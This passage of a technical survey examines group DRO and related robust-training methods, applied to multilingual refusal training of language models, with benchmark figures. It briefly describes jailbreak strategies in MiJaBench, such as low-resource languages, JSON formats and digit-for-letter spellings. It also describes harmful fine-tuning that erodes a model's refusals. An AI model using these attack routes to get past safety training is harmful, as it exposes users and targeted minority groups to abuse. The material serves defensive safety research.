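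On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the dataset's shortcut is mild, because negation words appear in only a small share of the sentences, and that balancing the groups is too drastic. Cutting each of the six groups to 1,521 examples leaves 9,126 of about 206,000. Group DRO can give an easy group less weight without discarding its examples.

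Balancing the groups by discarding data depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak regularization and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for equal sampling, but only 1.5 points for discarding. This agrees with the theory of Zhai and colleagues. A model that fits every training example learns much the same solution however the examples are weighted, but removing examples changes what it has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains mathematically why, when extreme examples are common, discarding data to equalize the groups can lower the worst-group error of classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

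Equal sampling can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy in long training runs. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis, reports such drops on CelebA and CivilComments, both when small groups appeared more often and when their examples had larger weights. Zhang attributes a similar collapse after class balancing to overfitting on the few examples that training repeats most. With a suitable form of class balancing, an image model with 88 million parameters had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 69.2 percent for one with 3.4 million, but without balancing, a larger model could do worse than a smaller one.

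### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a model trained on average risk often learns the features it needs to classify small groups, but that its last layer relies too much on the shortcut. A model they trained on ordinary Waterbirds images scored 73.8 percent on its worst group. The same model scored 93.7 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, so it had learned to recognize the birds.

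Their method trains a model in the usual way, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Only this small set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9 percent on Waterbirds, 88.3 on CelebA, 74.7 on MultiNLI and 70.1 on CivilComments, compared with 91.4, 88.9, 77.7 and 69.9 in the group DRO results they cite. The new layer takes minutes to train, while group DRO needs several full training runs to find good settings.

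Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this works. They varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training data and in the data for the new layer. Retraining helped significantly only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. With equally unbalanced data, it was no better than average-risk training, and on MultiNLI it was worse. The benefit therefore comes mainly from balance, not from training in two stages.

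Other studies have found limits to last-layer retraining. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group but still leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) compared group DRO with a version of last-layer retraining that reuses the training data. The two were about equal on Waterbirds, at 90.6 and 90.2 percent, but group DRO led by 89.3 to 80.7 percent on CelebA.

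Jo and colleagues then changed the smallest CelebA group so that the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. Group DRO fell to 59.8 percent and last-layer retraining to 50.3. Their method, which trains on small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of each example, reached 72.1. It allows larger changes in smaller groups, in proportion to 1/√n_g. If a Swahili safety set covers only weapons, the same kind of failure could occur when users ask about fraud, even if training gives Swahili a large weight.

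*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves several versions of a model during training, fits a balanced last layer to each, and only then chooses the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. A version that looks poor before its new last layer is fitted may be the best one afterward. The full method, which needs group labels only for the validation data, reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0 percent, up from 83.9 percent for the best earlier method with the same labels. Developers who plan to repair a model after training should likewise choose among saved versions only after repairing them.

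For refusal training, these comparisons make equal sampling of languages the baseline that group DRO has to beat. Group DRO is most likely to beat it when languages or attack families differ in difficulty as well as size. Last-layer retraining applies less directly to refusal training, because a chatbot's last layer affects the probability of every word it writes. It would also depend on whether the model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the weak language.

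### Regularizers for refusal training

Refusals are easy to memorize because they are short and repetitive. Suppose the target refusal is always the same ten words, and the model has learned to give each word after the first a probability of 99.9 percent. If it gives the first word a probability of 50 percent, the mean loss over the ten words is 0.07. If it gives the first word 99 percent, the mean loss is 0.002. Both losses look negligible, but in the first case the model starts to refuse only half the time.

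A harmless question has many good answers, so the loss on any one helpful reply usually stays well above zero unless training repeats it many times. A 200-word reply also contributes 20 times as many words to the mean loss as a ten-word refusal. If a group contains all the prompts in one language, its loss will therefore mostly measure how well the model predicts helpful replies. The developer could instead put harmful and harmless prompts in separate groups for each language, as Sagawa and colleagues did with waterbirds and landbirds on each background. That would show how the loss on refusals differs between languages, but the refusal groups would also be the first to reach zero loss.

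Training for only a few passes is the regularizer with the best support, since it worked with group DRO on BERT. When to stop should depend on how the model does on new harmful and harmless prompts in the weakest groups. Average validation loss is a poor guide, and Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points. Having only a few dozen validation prompts in a language would make the choice noisy, so some of the data collection effort has to go into validation sets.

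Low-rank updates limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, the two thin matrices at rank 8 have a total of 65,536 entries, or about 0.4 percent as many. This may still be enough to memorize a handful of standard refusals, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that the training loss will stay above zero.

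Existing tests of how low-rank updates affect fairness use average-risk training. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (Das, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) tested two language models fine-tuned on harmless completions of prompts that had produced toxic ones. At low ranks, the models kept most of their toxic behavior, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. In a separate test on classifying reviews and other short texts, lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between large and small groups. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent pattern across four image and language models. In many cases, low-rank updates were at least as fair as full fine-tuning.

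The results of Das and colleagues don't rule out low-rank updates for group DRO. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, average-risk training with a strong weight penalty also gave up accuracy on the smallest groups, and group DRO reversed this result with the same penalty. Group DRO might not do the same at a low rank, because a rank that is too low may not allow any model that refuses reliably in every language.

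A third option is to penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. This protects general abilities, but the penalty is largest for the languages that most need to change. Suppose the original model refuses harmful requests 90 percent of the time in English and 20 percent in Swahili, and training raises both to 99 percent. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergence is about 0.07 in English and 1.54 in Swahili, more than 20 times as large. With average-risk training and little Swahili data, the total loss may be lower if the model stays unsafe in Swahili. Group DRO could offset this by giving Swahili more weight, as long as the weight applies only to the refusal loss, not to the penalty.

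In preference training, the reference model already discourages drift. *TPO* (2026) combines a reference model, group weights updated with Sagawa and colleagues' rule, and small worst-case changes to the prompts. It also limits how far the group weights can move from a reference mixture. If four languages start at 25 percent each and the limit is 20 percentage points, no language can exceed 45 percent. This keeps training from concentrating on one small group that the model then memorizes, but it also restricts the extra weight a language can receive when the model really does perform much worse on it than on the others.

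Including a reference model in the method doesn't show that it helps the weakest group. To test that, researchers would have to vary the strength of the penalty with and without group weights, and do the same for the number of passes and the rank. They need both conditions because a regularizer that looks harmful in average-risk training may be what makes group DRO work.

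## Where group labels come from and what happens when they are wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for users' prompts. Some labels are easy to obtain and reliable, while others are open to dispute. Badly chosen groups can cancel the method's benefit.

### Cheap labels and disputed labels

Some group labels are easy to get. A program can identify the language of most prompts, the language of a translated prompt is already known, and a file's format shows whether it contains text, an image or speech. Data can also be grouped by source. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each source of training data, such as a collection of programming questions, as a group. One of its groups contains all the multilingual data, so the method can't give extra weight to just one language in which the model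 does poorly.

Other labels depend on judgment. A prompt may be half in Swahili and half in English. A prompt that asks the model to play a chemist and answer in JSON, a format for structured data, is both role play and a formatting trick. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, sort the jailbreaks in their test set, MiJaBench, into four strategies. One of these, representation shifting, covers low-resource languages, formats such as JSON, and spellings that replace letters with digits. If a developer used this strategy as a group, Swahili translations and oddly spelled English would share one weight, even if the model failed on only one of them.

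Standard group DRO also requires every example to belong to exactly one group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with CivilComments, whose 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. For group DRO, they instead used four groups based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) proposes giving each example a probability of belonging to each group, so a mixed-language prompt could count as 60 percent Swahili and 40 percent English.

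### Weak subgroups inside one language

MiJaBench shows how much grouping prompts by language can miss. It contains 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese, each asking for hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement from an existing dataset with a scenario and one of the four strategies. Brito and colleagues tested 14 models on the prompts and measured the defense rate, the share of attacks that a model resists. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human judgments 90.5 percent of the time.

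GPT-4o mini had an average defense rate of 28 percent in English. Among English prompts, it resisted 54 percent of attacks targeting Black people but only 12 percent of those targeting people with mental disabilities. If all English prompts were a single group, group DRO would raise or lower the weight of both kinds together.

The hateful statements differ from one minority group to another, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. The prompts can't explain all of it, because the pattern changes between models that received the same ones. For attacks on Jewish people, GPT-4o mini's defense rate was 13 points above its own average, while Llama 3.3 70B's was 8 points below. Across all 14 models, the gaps were smaller in Portuguese than in English. The defense rate for prompts about Black people was 12 points above average in English and 5 points above in Portuguese, and the rate for prompts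 about disability was 8 points below average in English and 4 points below in Portuguese.

A small gap between groups can mean that a model protects all of them poorly. The smallest Qwen 3 model treated all minority groups almost equally because it resisted only 2 percent of attacks. The 32-billion-parameter version resisted 16 percent, and its rates varied far more across groups. Brito and colleagues also note that their groups are coarse, since they did not test combinations such as Black women.

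### Groups that mix the wrong examples

A bad split can make it impossible for any set of group weights to remove a shortcut. Here is an invented refusal dataset, adapted from an example by Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. Half the prompts in each language use role play, and the table gives the share of prompts that are harmful:

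| Prompt style | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0% |
| Role play | 100% | 50% |

When the two languages have equal weight, 75 percent of the role-play prompts and 25 percent of the plain ones are harmful, so a model can lower its loss by treating role play as a sign of harm. These shares become 50 and 0 percent if all the weight is on Swahili, and 100 and 50 percent if it is all on English. The difference is 50 points whatever the weights, so group DRO with these two groups can't remove the correlation between role play and harm. It could if the groups combined style with harmfulness, because harmless role play would then have its own weight.

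Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained a model to sort tweets into four classes (normal, spam, abusive and hateful), and used another program to predict which of four English dialects each tweet was written in. Whatever groups they used in training, they measured accuracy on groups that combined dialect with class. Average-risk training reached 34.3 percent on the worst group. Group DRO reached 56.0 percent when it trained on the same combinations, but only 35.2 percent when it trained on the four dialects alone.

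The makeup of the dialect groups may explain this. About 60 percent of the tweets labeled African American English were abusive, compared with 18 percent of those labeled White-aligned. Giving the first group more weight therefore also gives more weight to examples that link the dialect with abuse. A developer who groups refusal data by language could face the same problem if most of the Swahili examples are harmful prompts.

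In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues deliberately split the CelebA photographs into two groups with conflicting shortcuts. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.1 percent with the proper groups to 42.9 percent, close to the 40.1 percent of average-risk training. Their remedy, which also weights individual examples within each group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.9 percent on the badly split photographs and 48.4 percent on the tweets grouped by dialect. But its average accuracy on the tweets was 72.0 percent, below group DRO's 79.6 percent.

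Imperfect group labels do less harm if they still distinguish examples where the shortcut gives the right answer from examples where it doesn't. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling. Together with hair color, these attributes gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the exact labels and 37.8 percent for average-risk training. Lipstick was probably a good enough substitute for gender because so few of the men wore it.

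### The cost of many small groups

CelebA has more than 160,000 training images, or about 2,500 for each of the 64 groups. Safety datasets are often much smaller. Dividing MiJaBench by language, minority group and strategy gives 88 groups of about 500 prompts. Dividing a dataset of 2,000 examples the same way would leave about 23 per group, few enough for a model to memorize quickly.

Small groups also make the estimated losses noisy. Suppose that the loss on single prompts varies around each group's mean with a standard deviation of 1, and that a training batch contains 64 prompts split evenly among the groups. With four groups, each estimate uses 16 prompts and has a standard error of 0.25. With 64 groups, each uses one prompt and has a standard error of 1. Even if every group were equally hard, the highest estimate would exceed the true loss by about 0.26 on average with four groups and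 about 2.3 with 64, assuming normally distributed noise. For much of its training, group DRO would be giving groups more weight because of noise.

Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, but the model changes in the meantime. Zang and colleagues used smoothed losses or rewards to count how often the worst source changed during training. It changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 in preference training and 20 in reinforcement learning. Individual experiments ranged from no changes to 124.

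Their method keeps a recent average of each source's loss, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and draws the next batch from the source with the highest sum. The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the effective number of recent observations. N shrinks by a constant factor at every step and rises by 1 when training draws from that source. If the factor is 0.99 and N starts at 25, N falls to about 9 after 100 steps without a draw, and the bonus grows by about 65 percent. Training will therefore eventually return to a neglected source, even if its last recorded loss was low.

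This method had the highest accuracy on the worst source in five of six main comparisons. For one 3-billion-parameter model, preference training with it reached 79.3 percent on the worst source, compared with 76.8 percent when training drew equally from all sources. These runs used two to four sources and dealt with general abilities, not refusals. Zang and colleagues leave larger models and more complicated data to future work.

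The number of groups should therefore depend on how much data each would have. A developer could measure attack success in fine subgroups and give separate training weights only to those where attacks succeed often and there is enough data to estimate the success rate. The remaining subgroups should still be tested, since a small test sample makes the result less certain but doesn't distort training.

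### Mislabeled groups and mislabeled answers

Errors in group labels weaken group DRO's guarantee. Suppose that 10 percent of the prompts labeled Swahili are English prompts with zero loss. If the measured loss on the group is 0.70, the loss on its real Swahili prompts is about 0.78. Swahili prompts labeled as another language could have any loss, because the group's measured loss excludes them. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on how much a model can violate a fairness criterion on the true groups when it satisfies that criterion on the groups as labeled. They also propose training methods that guarantee the criterion on the true groups.

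Wrong target answers cause a different problem, even if every group label is correct. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes a small experiment with two groups of 450 examples and a third of 100. The researchers flipped the answers of 20 percent of the examples in one of the large groups. No model in this setup could fit the flipped answers, so the loss on that group stayed the highest. Group DRO ended up training on that group alone, with almost no weight on the small group, which had clean data.

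Even standard benchmarks contain such errors. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6 to 94.1 percent. Mistranslations like the Bengali question about warming up a car could introduce similar errors into safety data by leaving a refusal attached to a harmless request. Developers should check a sample of a group's highest-loss examples before giving that group more weight.

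### Finding groups without labels

Robust training over single examples needs no group labels, but many methods try to recover the missing groups instead. *Just Train Twice*, an early and simple example, first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, with those examples repeated many times. The second stage minimizes average risk on this changed mixture, without the shifting weights of group DRO.

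On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5 percent). This group made up 19 percent of the model's errors but 1.2 percent of the training data. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for average-risk training and 91.4 percent for group DRO with full labels. Across four datasets, it closed an average of 75 percent of the gap between average-risk training and group DRO.

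Liu and colleagues found that the particular images among the errors hardly mattered. When they replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0 percent. How often they recomputed the errors mattered more, with accuracy at 77.1 percent when they did so every 10 passes through the data and 88.6 percent when they did so every 50. Fixed groups aren't always better, though. Panaganti and colleagues improved results on mathematics problems with groups that changed throughout training.

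Most of these methods still need some labeled validation data to choose their settings. The length of the first training stage is one such setting. If it is too long, the first model may memorize the training data and leave no errors to repeat, a weakness that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. Average accuracy is again a poor guide. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the results fell sharply:

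| Dataset | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |

The results in the second column are lower than the 72.6 and 47.2 percent from average-risk training with settings chosen by worst-group performance. The labeled set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images gave 86.9 percent, but half as many gave only 76.0 percent.

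Methods that select high-loss examples are vulnerable to wrong answers in the training data, because an example with a wrong answer looks like one from a neglected group. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) reports that *Just Train Twice* performed poorly on MultiNLI even when few of the answers were wrong. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows extra weight only for groups that a simple rule can describe, such as birds on an unusual background, which rules out random labeling mistakes. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead uses a small set with careful group labels to set the weights of the other training examples. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 percent of those other examples had wrong answers.

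Later methods nearly match the results of full labels on the standard image benchmarks. In a comparison by Jo and colleagues, a method called SSA used a limited validation set to find the groups. It reached 89.0 percent on Waterbirds and 89.8 percent on CelebA, both within two points of group DRO with the true labels. But clustering examples by general similarity may not find the groups that matter. When Zhou and colleagues sorted their tweets into eight clusters by meaning, group DRO reached 32.8 percent on the worst group, slightly less than average-risk training.

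### Groups found by simulating an attack

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) applied inferred groups to language model safety in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. They wanted to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer fine-tunes a safe model on new data and weakens its refusals. This can happen even if all the new data are harmless. The experiment closely resembles group DRO for refusal training, but its groups are neither languages nor attack families.

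Chen and colleagues found the groups by simulating the attack. They fine-tuned an already safe model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, mixed with 10 percent harmful examples. At intervals, they retested the model on the prompts from the original safety data. If the answer to a prompt changed from safe to harmful at any check, they put its example in the vulnerable group, and they put the rest in the invulnerable group. Many of the same examples were vulnerable each time in separate tests with different tasks and shares of harmful data. The model's loss on these examples was also more sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

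The safety training then starts again with these two groups. For each group, it minimizes

(1 − λ) × ℓ(θ) + λ × ℓ(θ + ε)

where ℓ(θ) is the group's ordinary loss and ℓ(θ + ε) is its loss after a small change ε to the model's parameters. The change has a fixed size and points in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest, as a stand-in for the damage that later fine-tuning might do. The setting λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its parameters shift.

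An adversarial sampler chooses which group to train on. Like the algorithm of Soma and colleagues, it draws groups in proportion to their current weights and corrects for this uneven sampling when it updates the weights. The weights affect how often the sampler draws each group but not the size of each model update.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on four tasks, with 10 percent harmful data in each. The harmful score is the share of answers to new harmful instructions that a moderation model classified as harmful:

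| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary safety training | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 32.87 | 20.00 |
| AG News (news topics) | 33.07 | 21.12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.63 | 31.08 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 30.48 | 27.09 |
| Average | 34.51 | 24.82 |

The best of three earlier defenses averaged 31.28. Accuracy on the four tasks was about the same as with ordinary safety training, at 56.77 percent compared with 56.23 percent. None of the tasks tests whether the model still answers harmless questions that look dangerous, so these accuracy figures don't measure over-refusal.

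The average improvement combines the effect of the groups with the effect of changing the parameters. Chen and colleagues separated them on SST-2 by altering one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Harmful score on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.00 |
| 10 percent of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| No groups | 26.42 |
| Fixed sampling by inverse group size | 28.64 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
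| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 |

If the version without groups still included the parameter changes, those changes account for about half of the 12.87-point improvement on SST-2, and the groups with their adaptive sampler account for the rest. The groups helped only when the sampling was adaptive. Fixed sampling by inverse group size and training on the vulnerable examples alone both did worse than using no groups.

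Swapping 10 percent of the examples raised the harmful score by about one point, which is within the sampling error of a test with 1,000 prompts. But the swaps were random, so each group kept most of its original character. Real labeling errors are often systematic, and random swaps don't test for those. For example, a language identifier that labels every mixed Swahili and English prompt as English would remove all such prompts from the Swahili group.

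Chen and colleagues also reused the groups they found with Llama 2 to train Qwen2.5-7B. After five passes of harmful fine-tuning on SST-2, the model's harmful score was 22.11, compared with 33.07 with ordinary safety training. Developers may therefore be able to find vulnerable examples once and share the labels between models, though the group weights would still have to adapt to each model.

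## Losses that cannot be compared between languages

Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, as if a high loss always meant that the group had the most to gain from training. But part of a group's loss may be irreducible, meaning that no model of the given kind could remove it. Training can lower only the rest, the excess loss. The table adds invented irreducible losses to the three-language example and shows the group weights after ten updates, with a step size of 1 and constant losses:

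| Language | Loss | Irreducible part | Excess loss | Weight based on loss | Weight based on excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Thai | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Thai has the most room for improvement, but Swahili gets almost all the weight. The irreducible loss also distorts the objective. Since no model can bring the Swahili loss below 1.4, the Thai loss could rise from 0.5 to 1.4 without raising the worst-group loss.

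### Why losses differ for other reasons

A loss summed over a whole answer grows with the answer's length. Averaging over tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, removes this effect but makes the loss depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Suppose a model gives an English refusal and its Swahili translation the same probability, 5 percent, so that each has a total loss of 3.0. If the tokenizer splits the English version into 10 tokens and the Swahili version into 30, the loss per token is 0.3 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, which makes Swahili look like the easier language.

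This problem can arise even if the tokenizer handles every script. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers. Neither produced any unknown tokens, and the languages differed mainly in how finely the tokenizers split their text.

Translation adds noise to the target answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which describes a joint test of safety in ten languages, reports that machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin and simplified characters, and needed heavy correction. A model trained on uncorrected translations could not predict where these slips would occur, so its Cantonese loss would stay high however well it refused.

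Some loss is unavoidable when correct answers vary. If half the Swahili refusals in a dataset open with "Samahani" (sorry) and the other half with "Siwezi" (I can't), and nothing in the prompt predicts which, the loss on the first word can't fall below 0.69. An English dataset whose refusals all open the same way has no such limit. Group DRO would then give Swahili more weight because its translators varied their wording.

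### Subtracting or dividing by a baseline

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* when they trained language models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per word, so lower is better. When reviews made up only 10 percent of the training data and news the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

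Oren and colleagues sorted the sentences into ten topics with a clustering program and trained for the worst mixture of topics. They capped each topic's weight at its share of the data divided by a constant α, so with α = 0.2 a topic with 10 percent of the data could receive at most half the weight. News is harder to predict than reviews, so training with the ordinary loss concentrated almost entirely on news. They therefore subtracted from each topic's loss a baseline that estimates how unpredictable the topic is. The full method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-risk training.

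The baseline came from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Such a simple model overestimates the irreducible loss, but an error that is the same for every topic doesn't change the weights. For example, subtracting an extra 0.5 from every loss multiplies all the updated weights by the same factor, and rescaling them to sum to one cancels it.

Loss can differ greatly between datasets. In *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match questions with relevant passages. After 1,000 steps, its loss was 3.93 on Yahoo Answers, 1.33 on MS MARCO (English web searches) and 0.69 on DuReader, a Chinese dataset. Even with a step size of 0.02, 100 updates with these losses would give Yahoo Answers about 180 times the weight of MS MARCO.

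Ma and colleagues divide each loss by the loss of a reference model trained by sampling the datasets equally. Division and subtraction can rank groups differently. If the reference losses in the three-language example equal the irreducible parts, the ratios are 2.0 for English, 5.0 for Thai and 1.1 for Swahili. Thai still ranks first, but English now ranks above Swahili. Ratios are also unstable when the reference loss is close to zero. If the reference model has memorized a group's examples and reached a loss of 0.001 on them, a loss of 0.01 gives that group a ratio of 10.

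They learned the weights with a small model and used them to set the sampling rates for six models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a retrieval benchmark in 18 languages, the main score was on average 2.4 points higher than with equal sampling. This improvement in average performance doesn't show whether the weakest language benefited.

### Limiting the mixtures in translation

Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, used language pairs as groups and found another weakness of group DRO. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO prefers the second model because its highest loss is slightly lower, although most developers would choose the first.

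Their alternative considers only mixtures close to the training data. If p_i is a language pair's share of the data and q_i is its weight, the mixture has to satisfy

½ × Σ p_i × (q_i / p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ

The left side is the χ²-divergence, which measures how far the weights are from the original shares. The constant ρ sets the limit. As long as no weight has to fall to zero, the highest loss over the allowed mixtures is

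average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the losses)

With equal shares and ρ = 0.1, this comes to 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the first model is better by this measure. The worst allowed mixture puts 54 percent of the weight on the hard language pair, whereas group DRO would put all of it there.

Zhou, Levy and colleagues also changed how the weights take effect. Multiplying the gradient by a group weight changes the size of the training step, and they found that this hurt translation models, which are sensitive to the learning rate. Their method, iterated best response, computes the worst allowed mixture after each pass through the data, draws a new dataset in those proportions, and trains on it as usual. It also subtracts from each loss a baseline taken from a model trained on average risk.

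They trained one model to translate from English into four languages, using about 5 million sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. Higher is better, but the scores are not comparable between languages, so each column needs to be read separately:

| Method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 23.82 | 33.09 | 9.28 | 13.29 | 19.87 |
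| Average-risk training, small languages sampled more | 22.67 | 32.36 | 10.04 | 16.09 | 20.29 |
| Group DRO | 20.81 | 29.43 | 10.29 | 15.52 | 19.01 |
| χ² set with iterated best response | 23.45 | 33.16 | 10.73 | 15.53 | 20.72 |

Compared with the fixed sampling in the second row, group DRO gained 0.25 points in Tamil and lost 2.93 in French. This version of group DRO already included the baseline correction, so the correction alone did not make it competitive. Resampling also mattered, since the average was only 19.99 when the χ² set was combined with weighted gradients.

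A poor baseline can give worse results than no baseline. In a second experiment, on translations of TED talks, the average BLEU score was 22.08 without a baseline and 22.21 with one from ordinary training. It fell to 21.37, slightly below average-risk training, when the baseline came from a model that had sampled all languages about equally. The smallest languages had only a few thousand sentences, and that model had memorized them. Its near-zero losses made these languages seem to have much more room for improvement than they did. A refusal dataset with a few hundred Swahili examples would be at least as easy to memorize.

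### CTC-DRO and the weight given to Spanish

In speech recognition, the baseline is hard to obtain. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2026), in *CTC-DRO*, know of no simple model that reliably estimates how hard a language is to transcribe, so they changed the batches and the weight update instead.

Their recognizers train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides a recording into short frames and assigns each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. Choosing one character or blank per frame gives a sequence, which becomes text after merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. With "–" as the blank, "n n – o o" and "– n o o –" both become "no". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that produce the correct text. In a longer recording, each sequence's probability is a product of more frame probabilities.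 The number of valid sequences also grows, but usually too slowly to compensate, so the loss tends to rise with length.

Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because the Spanish data contained many long recordings, even though Spanish was among the languages that the models transcribed best. Length is a poor guide to difficulty. In one set of languages, the Spanish recordings averaged 8.1 seconds and an ordinary model got 1.8 percent of the characters wrong. Recordings in Min Nan, a Chinese language, averaged 2.6 seconds, and the error rate was 60.8 percent.

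The first change fills each batch with about 50 seconds of audio from a single language and sums the losses, whereas group DRO averages them. A batch might contain 19 short Min Nan recordings or 6 longer Spanish ones. The weights change only after every language has had at least one batch.

The second change is a smoothed update. It multiplies each group's weight by

exp( η_q × L_g / (q_g + α) )

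and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Dividing by q_g + α slows the growth of weights that are already large. If two languages both have a loss of 1.0 but weights of 0.6 and 0.2, then with α = 0.1 the fractions are 1.43 and 3.33, so the language with the smaller weight catches up. A very large α brings back the ordinary group DRO update.

If the losses stay constant and no weight reaches zero, the weights settle where q_g + α is proportional to the loss. For the losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6, α = 0.1 gives weights of about 0.01, 0.18 and 0.80. With α = 0.5, which Bartelds and colleagues also tried, all the weight would still end up on Swahili. Smoothing can limit a high-loss language's weight, but it doesn't detect irreducible loss, and Thai still gets less weight than Swahili.

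Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of recordings per language. Each set mixed languages that an earlier model had found easy, average and hard. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the correct text's length, and it can exceed 100 because of the extra characters. The baseline is average-risk training with the same length-matched batches:

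| Set | Model | Worst language: baseline | Group DRO | CTC-DRO | Average: baseline | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MMS | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| 1 | XLS-R | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 2 | MMS | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 15.0 |
| 2 | XLS-R | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| 3 | MMS | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 15.3 |
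| 3 | XLS-R | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 | MMS | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | XLS-R | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 13.7 |
| 5 | MMS | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |
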